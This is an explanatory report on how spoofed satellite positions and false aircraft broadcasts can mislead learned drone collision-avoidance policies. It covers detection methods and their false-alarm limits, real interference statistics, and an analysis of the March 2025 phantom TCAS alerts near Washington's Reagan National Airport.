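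Whatever its training, a policy cannot distinguish a single falsified observation from an accurate one with the same values. Reports that put the ownship 220 m and the intruder 420 m from a crossing could be accurate, with a miss distance of 141 m, or they could come from the falsified encounter above, where the true miss distance is 57 m. A policy that receives only these numbers has to treat both cases the same way.

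A policy can still compensate for false positions by keeping a larger margin. Under Zongo and colleagues' bounds, each drone's position can be wrong by up to 60 m in both coordinates. For two drones crossing at right angles at the same speed, this can make the apparent miss distance up to 170 m too large. The policy would therefore need an apparent miss distance of 270 m to guarantee a true distance of 100 m. That would mean more speed changes and fewer drones in the same airspace, and much of the extra distance would be unnecessary when the data were accurate.

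Training can find a better compromise if false observations are rare and brief, because the drone can correct its course when accurate ones return. It cannot do so if the offset persists. If the offset also grows at 1 m/s, it exceeds the 170 m allowance in under three minutes, and a policy that receives only the latest reports cannot detect this.

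## Can false inputs be caught before the policy acts on them?

Some false inputs can be caught if the detector also has data that was not falsified, such as the drone's own acceleration or the strength of a neighbour's radio signal. The detector also has to work quickly, since the drones in the crossing example were only 16 seconds from their closest approach.

The table lists five checks and the falsified inputs that each can catch.

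| Check | False ownship position | False data about a real intruder | Phantom aircraft | Missing aircraft | Could a small drone carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors against GNSS | Yes, if the error appears suddenly | No | No | No | Yes, most already do |
| Measured range or bearing against a broadcast | Indirectly, if every neighbour seems misplaced | Yes, if the error is large enough | Yes | Only with radar, a camera or similar | Signal strength yes, radar often not |
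| Several ground receivers against one another | Yes, through the drone's own broadcast | Yes | Yes | Only if some receivers still hear it | It needs only a data link |
| Signal fingerprints | No | Only if another transmitter sent the message | Yes | No | So far tested on the ground |
| Message authentication | Partly, if the satellites sign their data | Only if someone else sent or altered the message | Yes, unless the sender has a valid key | No | Probably, as it is mostly software |

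Missing aircraft are the hardest case because most of these checks need a signal to examine.

### Inertial sensors and satellite signals

Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure a drone's motion without any outside signal. A navigation filter uses them to predict the next position, then compares the prediction with the satellite fix. In one dimension, a common test is

score = (reported position − predicted position)² / σ²

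where σ is the usual size of honest errors. If σ is 10 m, a sudden 60 m jump scores 36, while honest errors would exceed 10.8 only about once in 1,000 checks. According to *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025), spoofing that covers a wide area usually causes a sudden jump, which basic checks detect easily. Many receivers in use lack even those.

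Slow drift is much harder to catch. An offset that grows by 1 m/s adds only 1 m between checks, which gives a score of 0.01. Most filters also use satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate, so the prediction drifts along with the false position.

Keeping a separate inertial estimate avoids this only briefly. If the accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 m/s² (an invented figure), the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t². That is about 6 m after 16 seconds and 90 m after a minute, by which time the inertial estimate is less accurate than the drifting satellite position.

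A receiver can also examine the satellite signals. Real signals arrive from all over the sky, but a spoofer's usually come from one place. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes checking for the unnatural pattern that a single source creates in signal strengths, which ordinary receivers already measure. Many other methods need costly antennas or cryptographic authentication.

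Drones flying together can check for spoofing by comparing what their receivers measure. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests this in simulation for spoofing that shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount. The check relies on a nearby spoofer lying in a different direction from each drone, while a satellite lies in almost the same direction from all of them. As explained earlier, a shared shift matters more for avoiding buildings than for keeping the drones apart.

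The nearest parallel outside aviation is a study of ships. In *A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance*, Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a reward that falls when the GPS and inertial positions disagree. They report that the policy kept ships on safe paths during GPS spoofing in simulated encounters.

However, the reward exists only during training. At sea, the policy can respond to a disagreement between the two positions only if it can detect one from its inputs, for instance because they include both positions. The disagreement doesn't show which position is wrong, and a drift slow enough to pull the inertial estimate along with it would cause little disagreement to penalise.

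### Checking where a broadcast came from

ACAS X checks a neighbour's reported position by interrogating its transponder, as described earlier. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) lists other possible cross-checks, including optical sensors and networks of ground receivers. It finds no globally standardised way to validate such messages quickly enough for commercial avionics.

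Small drones have fewer options. Many have no sensor that reliably detects nearby aircraft, as Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. But every Remote ID receiver measures signal strength, which falls with distance d:

received power in decibels = β − 10γ log₁₀(d)

Here β depends mainly on the transmitter's power and γ on the surroundings. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026) sets γ at 2.34 and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 3.4 decibels. With those values, received signal strength differs by only 1.2 decibels between 500 m and 560 m, so a single reading can't reveal a 60 m error at that distance.

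More receivers and more messages make false positions easier to detect. Dickerson and colleagues simulated six ground receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 m. Their test fits a straight line to the received power against the logarithm of the claimed distance. The readings scatter randomly around the line if the claimed position is true, but deviate from it systematically if the position is false. Using 20 seconds of messages, the test detected a 200 m falsification 67% of the time, with one false alarm per 1,000 tests. An older approach, which estimates the transmitter's position and measures its distance from the claimed one, did no better than chance on the same data.

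Larger falsifications aren't always easier to detect. When the claimed position is very far away, its distances to all the receivers are nearly equal, and a stronger transmitter in different surroundings could explain the readings almost as well. In some directions, no test of this kind could reliably detect the falsification from 20 messages, however large it was. Remote ID messages don't include the transmit power. Dickerson and colleagues calculate that adding it would have made the worst-case evidence nine times as strong.

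*Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes checking ADS-B positions by comparing when a message arrives at several ground receivers with synchronised clocks. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so a message that reaches one receiver a microsecond before another came from a point 300 m closer to the first. Several such differences in distance fix the transmitter's position. A clock error of a tenth of a microsecond shifts one of these differences by 30 m, half of Zongo and colleagues' attack bound.

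An even simpler test checks which volunteers' receivers heard a message. For *Trust the Crowd*, a 2021 conference paper, Jansen, Niu and colleagues recorded which of 729 ADS-B receivers in Europe heard each message on one day. They divided the airspace into squares about 10 km wide and trained a classifier on which receivers usually hear messages from each square. A message is suspicious if its reported position is in one square but the receivers that heard it are typical of another.

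The system detected more than 96% of simulated GPS spoofing attacks that turned an aircraft's reported track by at least 5 degrees. The median detection delay was 15 to 17 minutes for 5-degree turns and ranged from about 5 to 42 minutes across all the turns tested, from 1 to 45 degrees. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow where fast reactions matter. The method also needs at least three honest receivers in range. The squares are as wide as Zongo and colleagues' delivery routes are long, so the system would not detect a 60 m error.

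Newer work with volunteers' receivers compares each aircraft's position with its recent track. In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) examined 607 million reports from Northeast Asia. Their method flags sudden jumps, discards those that look like clock errors at the receivers, and groups the rest into events that affect several aircraft. It found 250 events while an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon, South Korea, and none in the four weeks before.

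ADS-B messages include the aircraft's own estimate of how accurate its position is, but that estimate stayed high for more than 99% of the confirmed jumps during the warning period. A policy that relied on those estimates would have accepted nearly all the false positions.

The method can show which regions have interference, but it isn't designed for single encounters. It first looks for apparent speeds above 650 m/s, and that check would miss a drone's position jumping 60 m in a second. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined capability to detect all such radio threats in real time.

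### Fingerprints and message patterns

Small differences between transmitters leave traces in their radio signals. In 2019, *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* trained one network to recognise fake messages from these traces and another to identify individual aircraft. The first network caught 99.34% of fake messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of real ones. The second network identified the correct aircraft out of 238 in 96.66% of cases.

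These rates may not hold elsewhere. The researchers recorded the real messages outdoors and the fake ones in a shielded room or through a cable, so the network may have learned to recognise the setting as well as the transmitter. It also did poorly on unfamiliar attacks, catching 0.30% of replayed signal recordings after training only on invented aircraft. Fingerprinting also can't detect false positions from a real aircraft whose own receiver has been spoofed, because they come from the right transmitter.

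Recent detectors look for changes in the content of messages over time. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, first trained networks to predict the next values in normal flights, then to recognise flights with gradually altered data. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real (precision) with the share of attacks detected (recall):

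F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best network scored 98.9% but took 7.26 seconds, about half the time available in the crossing example. A faster network took 2.1 seconds and scored 94.3%. Both are meant for ground stations, which have more computing power than aircraft. Both were trained on airliner data updated every ten seconds, so a drone that changes speed every second would need a different model.

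### What authentication proves

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way. It can expose most phantom aircraft and impersonators. However, Dickerson and colleagues note that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. Ngamboé and colleagues add that a stolen key defeats the protection without warning, so they favour using detectors as well.

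The Remote ID standard has an optional signature scheme, but receivers need an internet connection to check the signatures. *TBRD* (2025) proposes TESLA, a method that works with broadcasts alone. The sender attaches a code computed with a secret key to each message and reveals the key a little later. Receivers store the message until the key arrives, then check the code. An impostor can't use the revealed key, because receivers reject any message that arrives after its key became public. The method therefore needs reasonably accurate clocks, and every verified position is slightly old.

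ADS-B is harder to change because its main frequency is close to saturation in some regions. *CABBA* (Ngamboe, 2025) found that no existing cryptographic scheme fully met the need to save bandwidth and work with older equipment, and proposed one based on TESLA. *ADS-B Auth* (Moskowitz, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body but not adopted as a standard, proposes combining TESLA with certificates that states would issue to each aircraft. A newer signal format that carries three times as much information would make room for the authentication codes.

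Satellites can sign their data too. The European system Galileo has done so since July 2025, according to *TBRD*. Signing makes a satellite's data harder to forge, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. A spoofer can therefore still cause a false position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, which leaves the signed data valid.

### A guard on the drone's commands

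*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) places a small network, the monitor, after the policy instead of before it. The monitor protects a drone against malicious software that changes the policy's commands before they reach the motors. It receives each command together with a summary of the drone's recent motion and a prediction of where the intended command should have taken the drone, then passes the command on or corrects it. During training, a "teacher" version is given information on which commands were altered, and a "student" version learns to make the same corrections from the drone's motion alone.

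When the attack altered one of four command values, the guarded drone completed 95% of its missions without a crash. An ordinary learned controller completed about 40%, and ARMOR, which Dash and colleagues designed to handle false sensor data, completed about 50%. When the attack altered all four values at once, the guarded drone completed 67% of missions and the other two completed none.

These tests covered flight control but not traffic avoidance, since a single simulated quadcopter flew between waypoints with no other aircraft nearby. Salehi and Pattabiraman also exclude GPS spoofing from the attacks they consider. If false data led a policy to brake at a crossing, nobody would have tampered with the command, so a monitor trained to restore the policy's intended commands should let it through.

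### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a detector examines one million encounters, 100 of which involve falsified data. These counts are invented, but the detection and false-alarm rates come from the 2019 fingerprint network, applied here to whole encounters instead of single messages.

| Invented example | Encounters | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data | 100 | 99 |
| Accurate data | 999,900 | about 4,300 |

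Only about 2.3% of the alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = aD / [aD + (1 − a)F]

where a is the share of encounters under attack, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the rate of attacks.

A detector can have a high F1 score in testing and still have this problem. This detector's F1 score is 99% if half the encounters in a test are attacks, but it would be 4% with the share of attacks in the invented example.

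Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A drone that ran this test every second of a 500-second flight would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce that chance to almost nothing but delay detection by two seconds. However, innocent errors, such as those caused by reflections from buildings, can last for several seconds, so repeated alarms are weaker evidence of false data than they would be if the errors were independent.

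A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise them in use. Jansen and colleagues had no false alarms on 1,000 flights, but they had used those same flights to set the alarm threshold, making it just low enough to avoid any. Even if 1,000 new flights had also produced none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day if there are 10,000 daily flights.

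The same detector is much more useful where interference is common. If one encounter in ten involved falsified data, 96% of the detector's alarms would be correct. A regional monitor like the one Park and colleagues built could therefore signal drones to give alarms more weight when interference is common nearby.

### What should the drone do after an alarm?

Webb and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although their drones used a look-ahead planner rather than a learned policy. They simulated 4 to 16 delivery drones in a square kilometre, along with one aircraft that broadcast a false position and took no avoiding action. The drones sent their signal-strength readings to a ground station, which estimated the aircraft's true position and sent them a region to avoid. They compared this with drones that accepted every reported position. They ran each case 30 times and counted approaches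 within 50 m as near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

| Honest drones | NMACs with the false reporter, reports trusted | Same, region avoided | NMACs between honest drones, reports trusted | Same, region avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.63 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 3.70 |
| 16 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 6.77 | 6.77 |

With 16 drones, avoiding the region cut NMACs with the false reporter by about 90%. With eight drones, it prevented 0.63 of these NMACs per run, but NMACs between honest drones rose by 0.43 per run, which cancelled most of the benefit. The runs varied enough that this rise could be chance, but one would expect a rise when several drones swerve around the same region.

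With only four drones, the system performed slightly worse than trusting every report. The estimated position was typically off by 334 m, and the region contained the aircraft less than half the time. The region's radius was about 82 m with four drones and 88 m with 16, so it did not grow when the estimate was at its worst. This conflicts with Webb and colleagues' expectation that their design will fail safely because the region should grow when the estimate is poor.

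The simulation also triggered the alarm automatically after five seconds and identified the right aircraft, so it measures the response to a correct alarm but provides no evidence about false ones.

**Widening the margins** lets the policy still account for every aircraft, but it uses more airspace. Going from 100 m to the 270 m calculated in the previous section makes the area of the protected circle around a drone about seven times as large. On a fixed route, a drone that slows to widen the gap ahead also narrows the gap behind.

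**Ignoring one source** is reasonable if another can replace it. In the inertial example, a drone could fly without GNSS for a 16-second encounter and be only about 6 m off. Ignoring a neighbour's report is much riskier, because the neighbour may be real. In the base-rate example, a drone that rejected every flagged aircraft would drop about 43 real ones for each false one. At the crossing where two drones will pass 57 m apart, this defence would remove the other drone from the ownship's data, and the ownship would take no avoiding action. Keeping the suspicious aircraft in the data, with a larger margin around it, usually causes only some delay.

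**Handing over to a simpler rule** helps if the network is overreacting to a small change in its inputs, but not if the position is wrong, because the rule would use the same false data. Neighbouring drones trained alongside copies of the learned policy may also fail to predict the rule's manoeuvres. An alarm that goes on and off could switch the drone back and forth between the policy and the rule.

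A drone that lands eventually leaves the traffic, but it first has to descend through heights where others may be flying, and it needs a trustworthy position to find a safe place to land. If interference covers an area, many drones could get the alarm and descend at once. Stopping to hover avoids the descent but blocks the route. A drone following 600 m behind at 20 m/s would be within 100 m after 25 seconds unless it slowed. Hovering also makes a drone's position harder to verify. In Dickerson and colleagues' simulation, 20 seconds of signal-strength readings ruled out arbitrarily large undetected falsifications at 69% of positions for a moving drone, but at only 55% for a hovering one.

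## How far do simulated results carry over to real airspace?

The experiments on learned policies begin with false data already in the policy's input. In real airspace, false data causes a near mid-air collision only if an attack occurs, the aircraft accepts the data, other traffic is near, the policy chooses badly and nothing else prevents the close approach. For one flight, the probability is

P(NMAC from false data) = P(attack) × P(accepted) × P(encounter) × P(policy errs) × P(nothing intervenes)

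where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The encounters have to include traffic that would have passed safely, because a false alarm can turn a safe pass into a conflict.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack affects one delivery flight in 1,000, half of the drones accept the false data, and 10% of those meet other traffic while their data are false. If the policy then errs in 5% of encounters and nothing else prevents an NMAC in 20% of those cases, false data cause one NMAC in two million flights. At 500 seconds a flight, that is one per 280,000 flight hours, more frequent than the one per 400,000 hours needed to match general aviation in the earlier calculation. A policy that erred 72% less often, the improvement Zongo and colleagues measured at their highest corruption rate, would reduce this to about one per million hours. Attacks ten times as common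 as assumed would more than cancel that gain.

| Link | How the simulations treat it | What real operations can show |
|---|---|---|
| An attack occurs | Researchers choose how often | Reports and recordings of interference, mostly from airliners |
| The aircraft accepts the data | Assumed | Behaviour of real receivers and avoidance equipment |
| Other traffic is near | Depends on the simulated routes and density | Radar records for crewed aircraft, little for drones |
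| The policy errs | Estimated | Nothing yet from the experiments described so far |
| Nothing else intervenes | Mostly assumed, though other aircraft sometimes react | Incidents, and pilots' behaviour in flight simulators |

### How common is interference?

According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported jamming was 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing was 193% higher. Some of the rise in spoofing reports may reflect crews getting better at recognising it.

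Automatic onboard recordings avoid this problem, but the counts so far cover lost signals, not false ones. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, a provisional figure that may rise. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing from the same recordings.

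The available count of spoofing incidents is second-hand and very uncertain. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, summarizes an *Aviation Week* article in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The summary gives an EASA figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher. There were 38.7 million airline flights worldwide that year, so 6,000 incidents is one per 6,450 flights, and 50 times as many is one per 129. Both rates are probably too low for the flights EASA covers, since its reports come mainly from Europe but the flight total is worldwide. The frequency of spoofing is therefore uncertain by a factor of 50, even without considering drones.

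Interference is also concentrated in certain places. EASA (2026) listed 43 flight information regions, the blocks into which authorities divide airspace, as affected in the week before 25 November 2026. Six of them, including Sofia, Lahore and Yangon, showed signs of spoofing. Long-haul operators quoted in the RNT Foundation's summary say almost all their flights from Europe to Asia-Pacific and the Middle East encounter interference. Interference can also occur far from any war, as in the 9 November disruption that Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*.

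EASA's method could miss slow spoofing. It detects jamming from groups of aircraft that begin reporting poor position accuracy, and spoofing from impossible speeds between successive positions. An offset that grows at 1 m/s would trigger neither test if the receiver kept reporting good accuracy, as receivers did during most of the position jumps that Park and colleagues studied near Incheon.

Interference comes in blocks, so the same average rate of false data can lead to very different numbers of NMACs. Suppose 5.7% of a drone fleet's readings were false, a figure borrowed from IATA's rate for lost signals. If the false readings were spread evenly, the corruption rate R would be 0.057, at which Zongo and colleagues' nominal policy had almost no NMACs. Now suppose nearly the same amount of false data were concentrated in 5.7% of their simulated episodes, with an R of 0.95 in those and accurate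 data in the rest. The nominal policy had about 18 NMACs per episode at an R of 0.95, so the average across all episodes would be about one.

The United States has no complete official estimate of the risks from spoofing and jamming. GAO's September 2026 audit found that the FAA had identified both as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the measures against them. The FAA fully followed two of eight recommended practices for working with other agencies and partly followed the other six. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

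The audit also covered text messages between controllers and pilots, which an attacker could use to send a false cancellation of a clearance. An automated aircraft would therefore need safeguards against false messages as well as false position data.

The FAA does not continuously monitor for interference, so it investigates only after someone reports a problem. FAA officials blamed tight budgets for the lack of monitoring, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a summary published in November. The summary describes a 2022 case around Dallas that GAO classifies as spoofing. It delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots switched to ground-based navigation aids and radar guidance.

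### Do aircraft accept the false data?

IATA's risk assessment found that, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A delivery flight in Zongo and colleagues' simulation lasts about eight minutes, so a drone with a receiver that slow to recover could fly its whole route without a usable position. IATA also warns that spoofing can produce a false position without setting off any cockpit alert.

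These figures are for airliners, and a small drone's acceptance rate could be higher or lower. The drone has a different receiver, flies among buildings and may be much closer to the transmitter. Its autopilot may also reject a sudden jump but accept a gradual change, as in the camera experiment described earlier. The probability has to be measured in trials of the particular receiver and autopilot.

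Engineers long had reason to think that it would be hard to create false traffic for airliners. TCAS, like ACAS X, measures the distance to another aircraft itself, by timing that aircraft's reply. Earlier attempts to deceive working equipment had failed to falsify this measurement.

In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) worked in a laboratory with a certified aircraft test system. They made false aircraft appear on the collision avoidance display and triggered resolution advisories (instructions to manoeuvre). The equipment accepted the false aircraft even though it measures distance independently. The test did not show how reliably an attacker could do this to aircraft in flight, or how crews and controllers would respond.

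In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory about two weaknesses in the system. One allows false aircraft to appear to TCAS, and CISA listed no remedy for it. The other could stop TCAS from giving manoeuvre advice, but operators can remove it by upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder. CISA considered both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and knew of no case where they had been.

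### The alerts near Washington

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, airliners approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received warnings from about 6:10 to 9:10 in the morning about an aircraft that nobody could find. *Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, reconstructs the events from public recordings of radio communications and aircraft broadcasts.

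Eight of the ten flights identified as affected reported resolution advisories, and the other two reported only the milder traffic advisories. The jets were following the Potomac River towards runway 19 when the advisories came, and the resolution advisories were to descend. Two crews reported being at around 1,200 feet at the time. Three aircraft abandoned their approaches. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

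None of the crews saw the aircraft, and the control tower had no known traffic there. At least two flights had clearance for a visual approach, which requires three miles of visibility. TCAS showed the intruder within one nautical mile every time, at a median distance of about 370 m. In 106 of the 110 advisory messages that the airliners broadcast, the intruder's altitude was 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet, probably because of transmission errors.

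OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operators, reported that the crews followed their avoidance procedures correctly and that no aircraft lost separation. Six of the events came within 11 minutes of each other. *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, by Hoag and Sirigu of the satellite aircraft-tracking company Aireon, reports more than 5,000 advisories worldwide in February 2025. But the area where these events occurred normally has fewer than three a month.

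### The case for a deliberate transmission

Longo and colleagues argue by elimination. An equipment fault is unlikely, because the affected jets all showed the same pattern even though they came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021. A real aircraft should have been visible to pilots or radar. A drone would have had to hold a constant altitude while keeping up with jets flying at about 80 m/s, and would not normally carry the necessary transponder.

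The reported distances rule out an ordinary stationary transmitter. If the intruder had been at one fixed point, circles drawn around each jet, with the reported distances as their radii, would all pass through that point, but they have no common intersection. Either the source was moving with the traffic, or it was on the ground and its signals made it seem closer than it was. Longo and colleagues favour the second explanation, and showed in a shielded enclosure that equipment on the ground could produce such false distances.

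This is good evidence that something transmitted replies imitating an aircraft. The laboratory test shows that the proposed method works but not that anyone used it that morning. The argument also doesn't establish a hostile motive, although the paper's summary describes the events as evidence of a cyberattack.

To locate the source, Longo and colleagues used the messages that an aircraft broadcasts during a resolution advisory. For an intruder with this older type of transponder, they include its apparent distance and bearing. The method, a particle filter, scatters 1,000 candidate positions across the map and updates a weight for each one after every message:

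new weight = old weight × (fit to the bearing) × (fit to the distance)

A candidate gets the highest score for bearing if it lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction. The score falls as the error grows and is almost zero beyond 27 degrees, the largest error the TCAS specification allows. A candidate gets the highest score for distance if it lies between the reported distance and that distance plus the largest falsification thought possible. When a few candidates have most of the weight, the method draws new candidates around them and continues. The final estimate is the weighted average of the candidates' positions.

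The bearings are poor, and about a third of those from Washington were outliers, so the method first discards any that disagree with most of the others. In 300,000 simulated attacks, the median error was 855 m for the form of attack that best matched the Washington events. The method assumes a single stationary source. When Longo and colleagues simulated a moving one, the typical area of uncertainty grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres. Investigators would see from such a large area that the assumption was wrong.

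For the Washington data, the best estimate of the source's location was 892 m from the centre of P-56B, a small area of restricted airspace near the approach path. Longo and colleagues also give P-56B a likelihood of 94.1%, meaning that the average density of candidates around it was 94.1% of the density around the best estimate. The two places therefore fitted the data almost equally well, but the figure is not the probability that the source was at P-56B. The method's typical error of 855 m was also too large to distinguish P-56B from its surroundings.

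The method's main advantage is speed. It narrowed the source's location to 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert, after two aircraft had encountered the phantom. However, that region has only a 33% chance of containing the source, even if all the method's assumptions hold. Investigators could start their search there, but they would often have to look further.

### The counter-drone explanation

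The main rival explanation came from a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025, where Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology. He said the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. Cruz asked Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, whether this was correct, and Rocheleau replied, "Yes, sir, that's correct." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* and FlightGlobal both reported the exchange.

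A Secret Service spokesperson denied to FLYING that the agency had tested drone systems in the Washington area on 1 March. The Navy did not respond to FLYING's questions.

A letter of 14 April from Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two House committees, gave more detail, citing an FAA briefing to congressional staff (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system for use within certain limits, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without notifying the agency.

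Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had been testing the system or responding to a possible drone. The accounts may be compatible, because the denial quoted in FLYING covers only testing, and the agency could have switched the system on without conducting a test.

The two technical accounts are also more compatible than they first appear. Longo and colleagues acknowledge the FAA's finding and point out that a counter-drone system could in principle create false traffic to keep aircraft away. They also suggest, as an illustration and without evidence, that a foreign government could have placed a transmitter near restricted airspace to cast suspicion on US agencies. OPSGROUP's early list of innocent causes included reflections, software faults and accidental radio interference. Hoag and Sirigu thought the constant altitude ruled out common TCAS errors, but left open whether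 the source was in the air or on the ground.

The counter-drone system is the best-supported source. The FAA identified it by measuring the radio spectrum, and the location estimate, based on different data, is consistent with a source in that area. It is less clear how the system produced an apparent aircraft at a steady 2,300 feet. The interference Cruz described, from sharing a frequency band, doesn't obviously explain that. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, had published an official explanation.

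Whatever the motive, working avoidance equipment on several aircraft responded to a phantom aircraft, and crews changed course because of it. CISA's view that this was unlikely outside a laboratory now looks too confident if it covers accidental or official transmissions as well as criminal ones. The incident is also a real case of a phantom aircraft, which the experiments on learned policies did not include. But it ended without a loss of separation, so it does not support the assumption that every manoeuvre prompted by false data leads to a close approach.

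### What pilots do with a false alert

Pilots are a weak safeguard against false resolution advisories. NTSB (2026) notes that pilots learn to obey advisories immediately, because hesitation can be fatal when the threat is real. At Washington, crews followed the advisories even though they couldn't see the other aircraft.

Repeated false alerts can lead pilots to distrust a warning system or switch it off. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) put 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator and attacked one of three systems: the collision avoidance system (TCAS), the ground proximity warning system, or the radio guidance used for landing. All three kinds of attack caused disruption, such as avoidance manoeuvres, abandoned approaches and diversions. They also increased pilots' workload and reduced their trust in the attacked system. In 38% of cases,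 the pilots switched that system off entirely.

By the estimates cited earlier, TCAS on one aircraft cuts collision risk to about 0.13 of what it would be without the system. If 38% of crews turned it off after an attack, the average would be

0.62 × 0.13 + 0.38 × 1 ≈ 0.46

While TCAS was off, the risk from real traffic would be about three and a half times as high as with it on. This is only a rough illustration, because the 38% covers all three systems and the rate for TCAS alone could differ. Pilots in a simulator may also expect trouble and react differently from a crew on a routine flight. Of the participating pilots, 93.3% thought training for such attacks could be valuable.

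A delivery drone's operator might disable an avoidance function that kept stopping deliveries for no visible reason. A simulation that measures only the immediate manoeuvre misses this later risk.

### Where the simulations are too pessimistic

Airliners have several protections that the simulated aircraft lack. Crews can compare the satellite position with ground-based navigation aids, and controllers can check it against radar. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen, IATA's head of operations and safety, stresses that airliners can still navigate safely after losing GPS. The Dallas incident fits that view, since it mainly caused delays.

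Accident rates also have not obviously increased as spoofing reports have risen. IATA put the rate at 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 and close to the five-year average of 1.27. However, accidents are so rare that a small additional risk would not show up in these totals. IATA also counts only commercial aircraft of at least 5,700 kg, which excludes delivery drones.

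Relying on human help also has drawbacks. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), a safety article for EASA, explains that interference leaves the aircraft fully controllable but adds to the crew's workload. At first, crews may not know whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby. A controller who has to guide many such aircraft at once has less time for each.

Height separation would make many simulated encounters harmless. Suppose two drones fly at random heights within a band 100 m deep, and an NMAC requires them to be within 30 m vertically. The chance that they are that close in height is

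1 − (1 − 30/100)² = 0.51

so random heights would roughly halve the number of NMACs compared with a simulation at a single height. Assigning different heights to crossing routes could remove most of the rest. Airliners and many drones measure height by air pressure, which false satellite signals don't change. The benefit is smaller where routes merge or where drones climb and descend at delivery sites.

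A high NMAC count in a drone simulation can't be applied to airliners because airliners have these protections. The simulations are less pessimistic than they look for the drones themselves, because a small delivery drone usually has no pilot watching for traffic and no controller following it on radar.

### Where they are too optimistic

The most important difference between the simulation and real airspace is how long false data can last. Interference over an area can last for hours, far longer than the runs of false data in Zongo and colleagues' simulation. A spoofed drone might get no accurate reading until it left the area.

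Delays also leave less time to avoid a collision. In the earlier crossing example, two speed increases were enough to avoid an NMAC only if the first came within about 1.8 seconds. A real drone needs part of that time to receive the message, check it and change speed. With a total delay of two seconds, the same two increases would be too late, even with accurate data.

Real aircraft also carry different equipment, which doesn't always work, while many simulations give every aircraft the same policy and a working transmitter. After the collision near Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate hearing that ground stations had received no ADS-B data from the Army helicopter involved for 730 days before the accident. The NTSB then checked the other 24 helicopters in the same battalion and found that eight were not transmitting even with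 ADS-B switched on. Investigators did not know why, and five of the eight later started transmitting again.

No attacker was involved, but a policy that depended on broadcasts would have received no data on any of those eight helicopters, and nothing in its input would have indicated a fault. The crews might have believed that they were visible to others.

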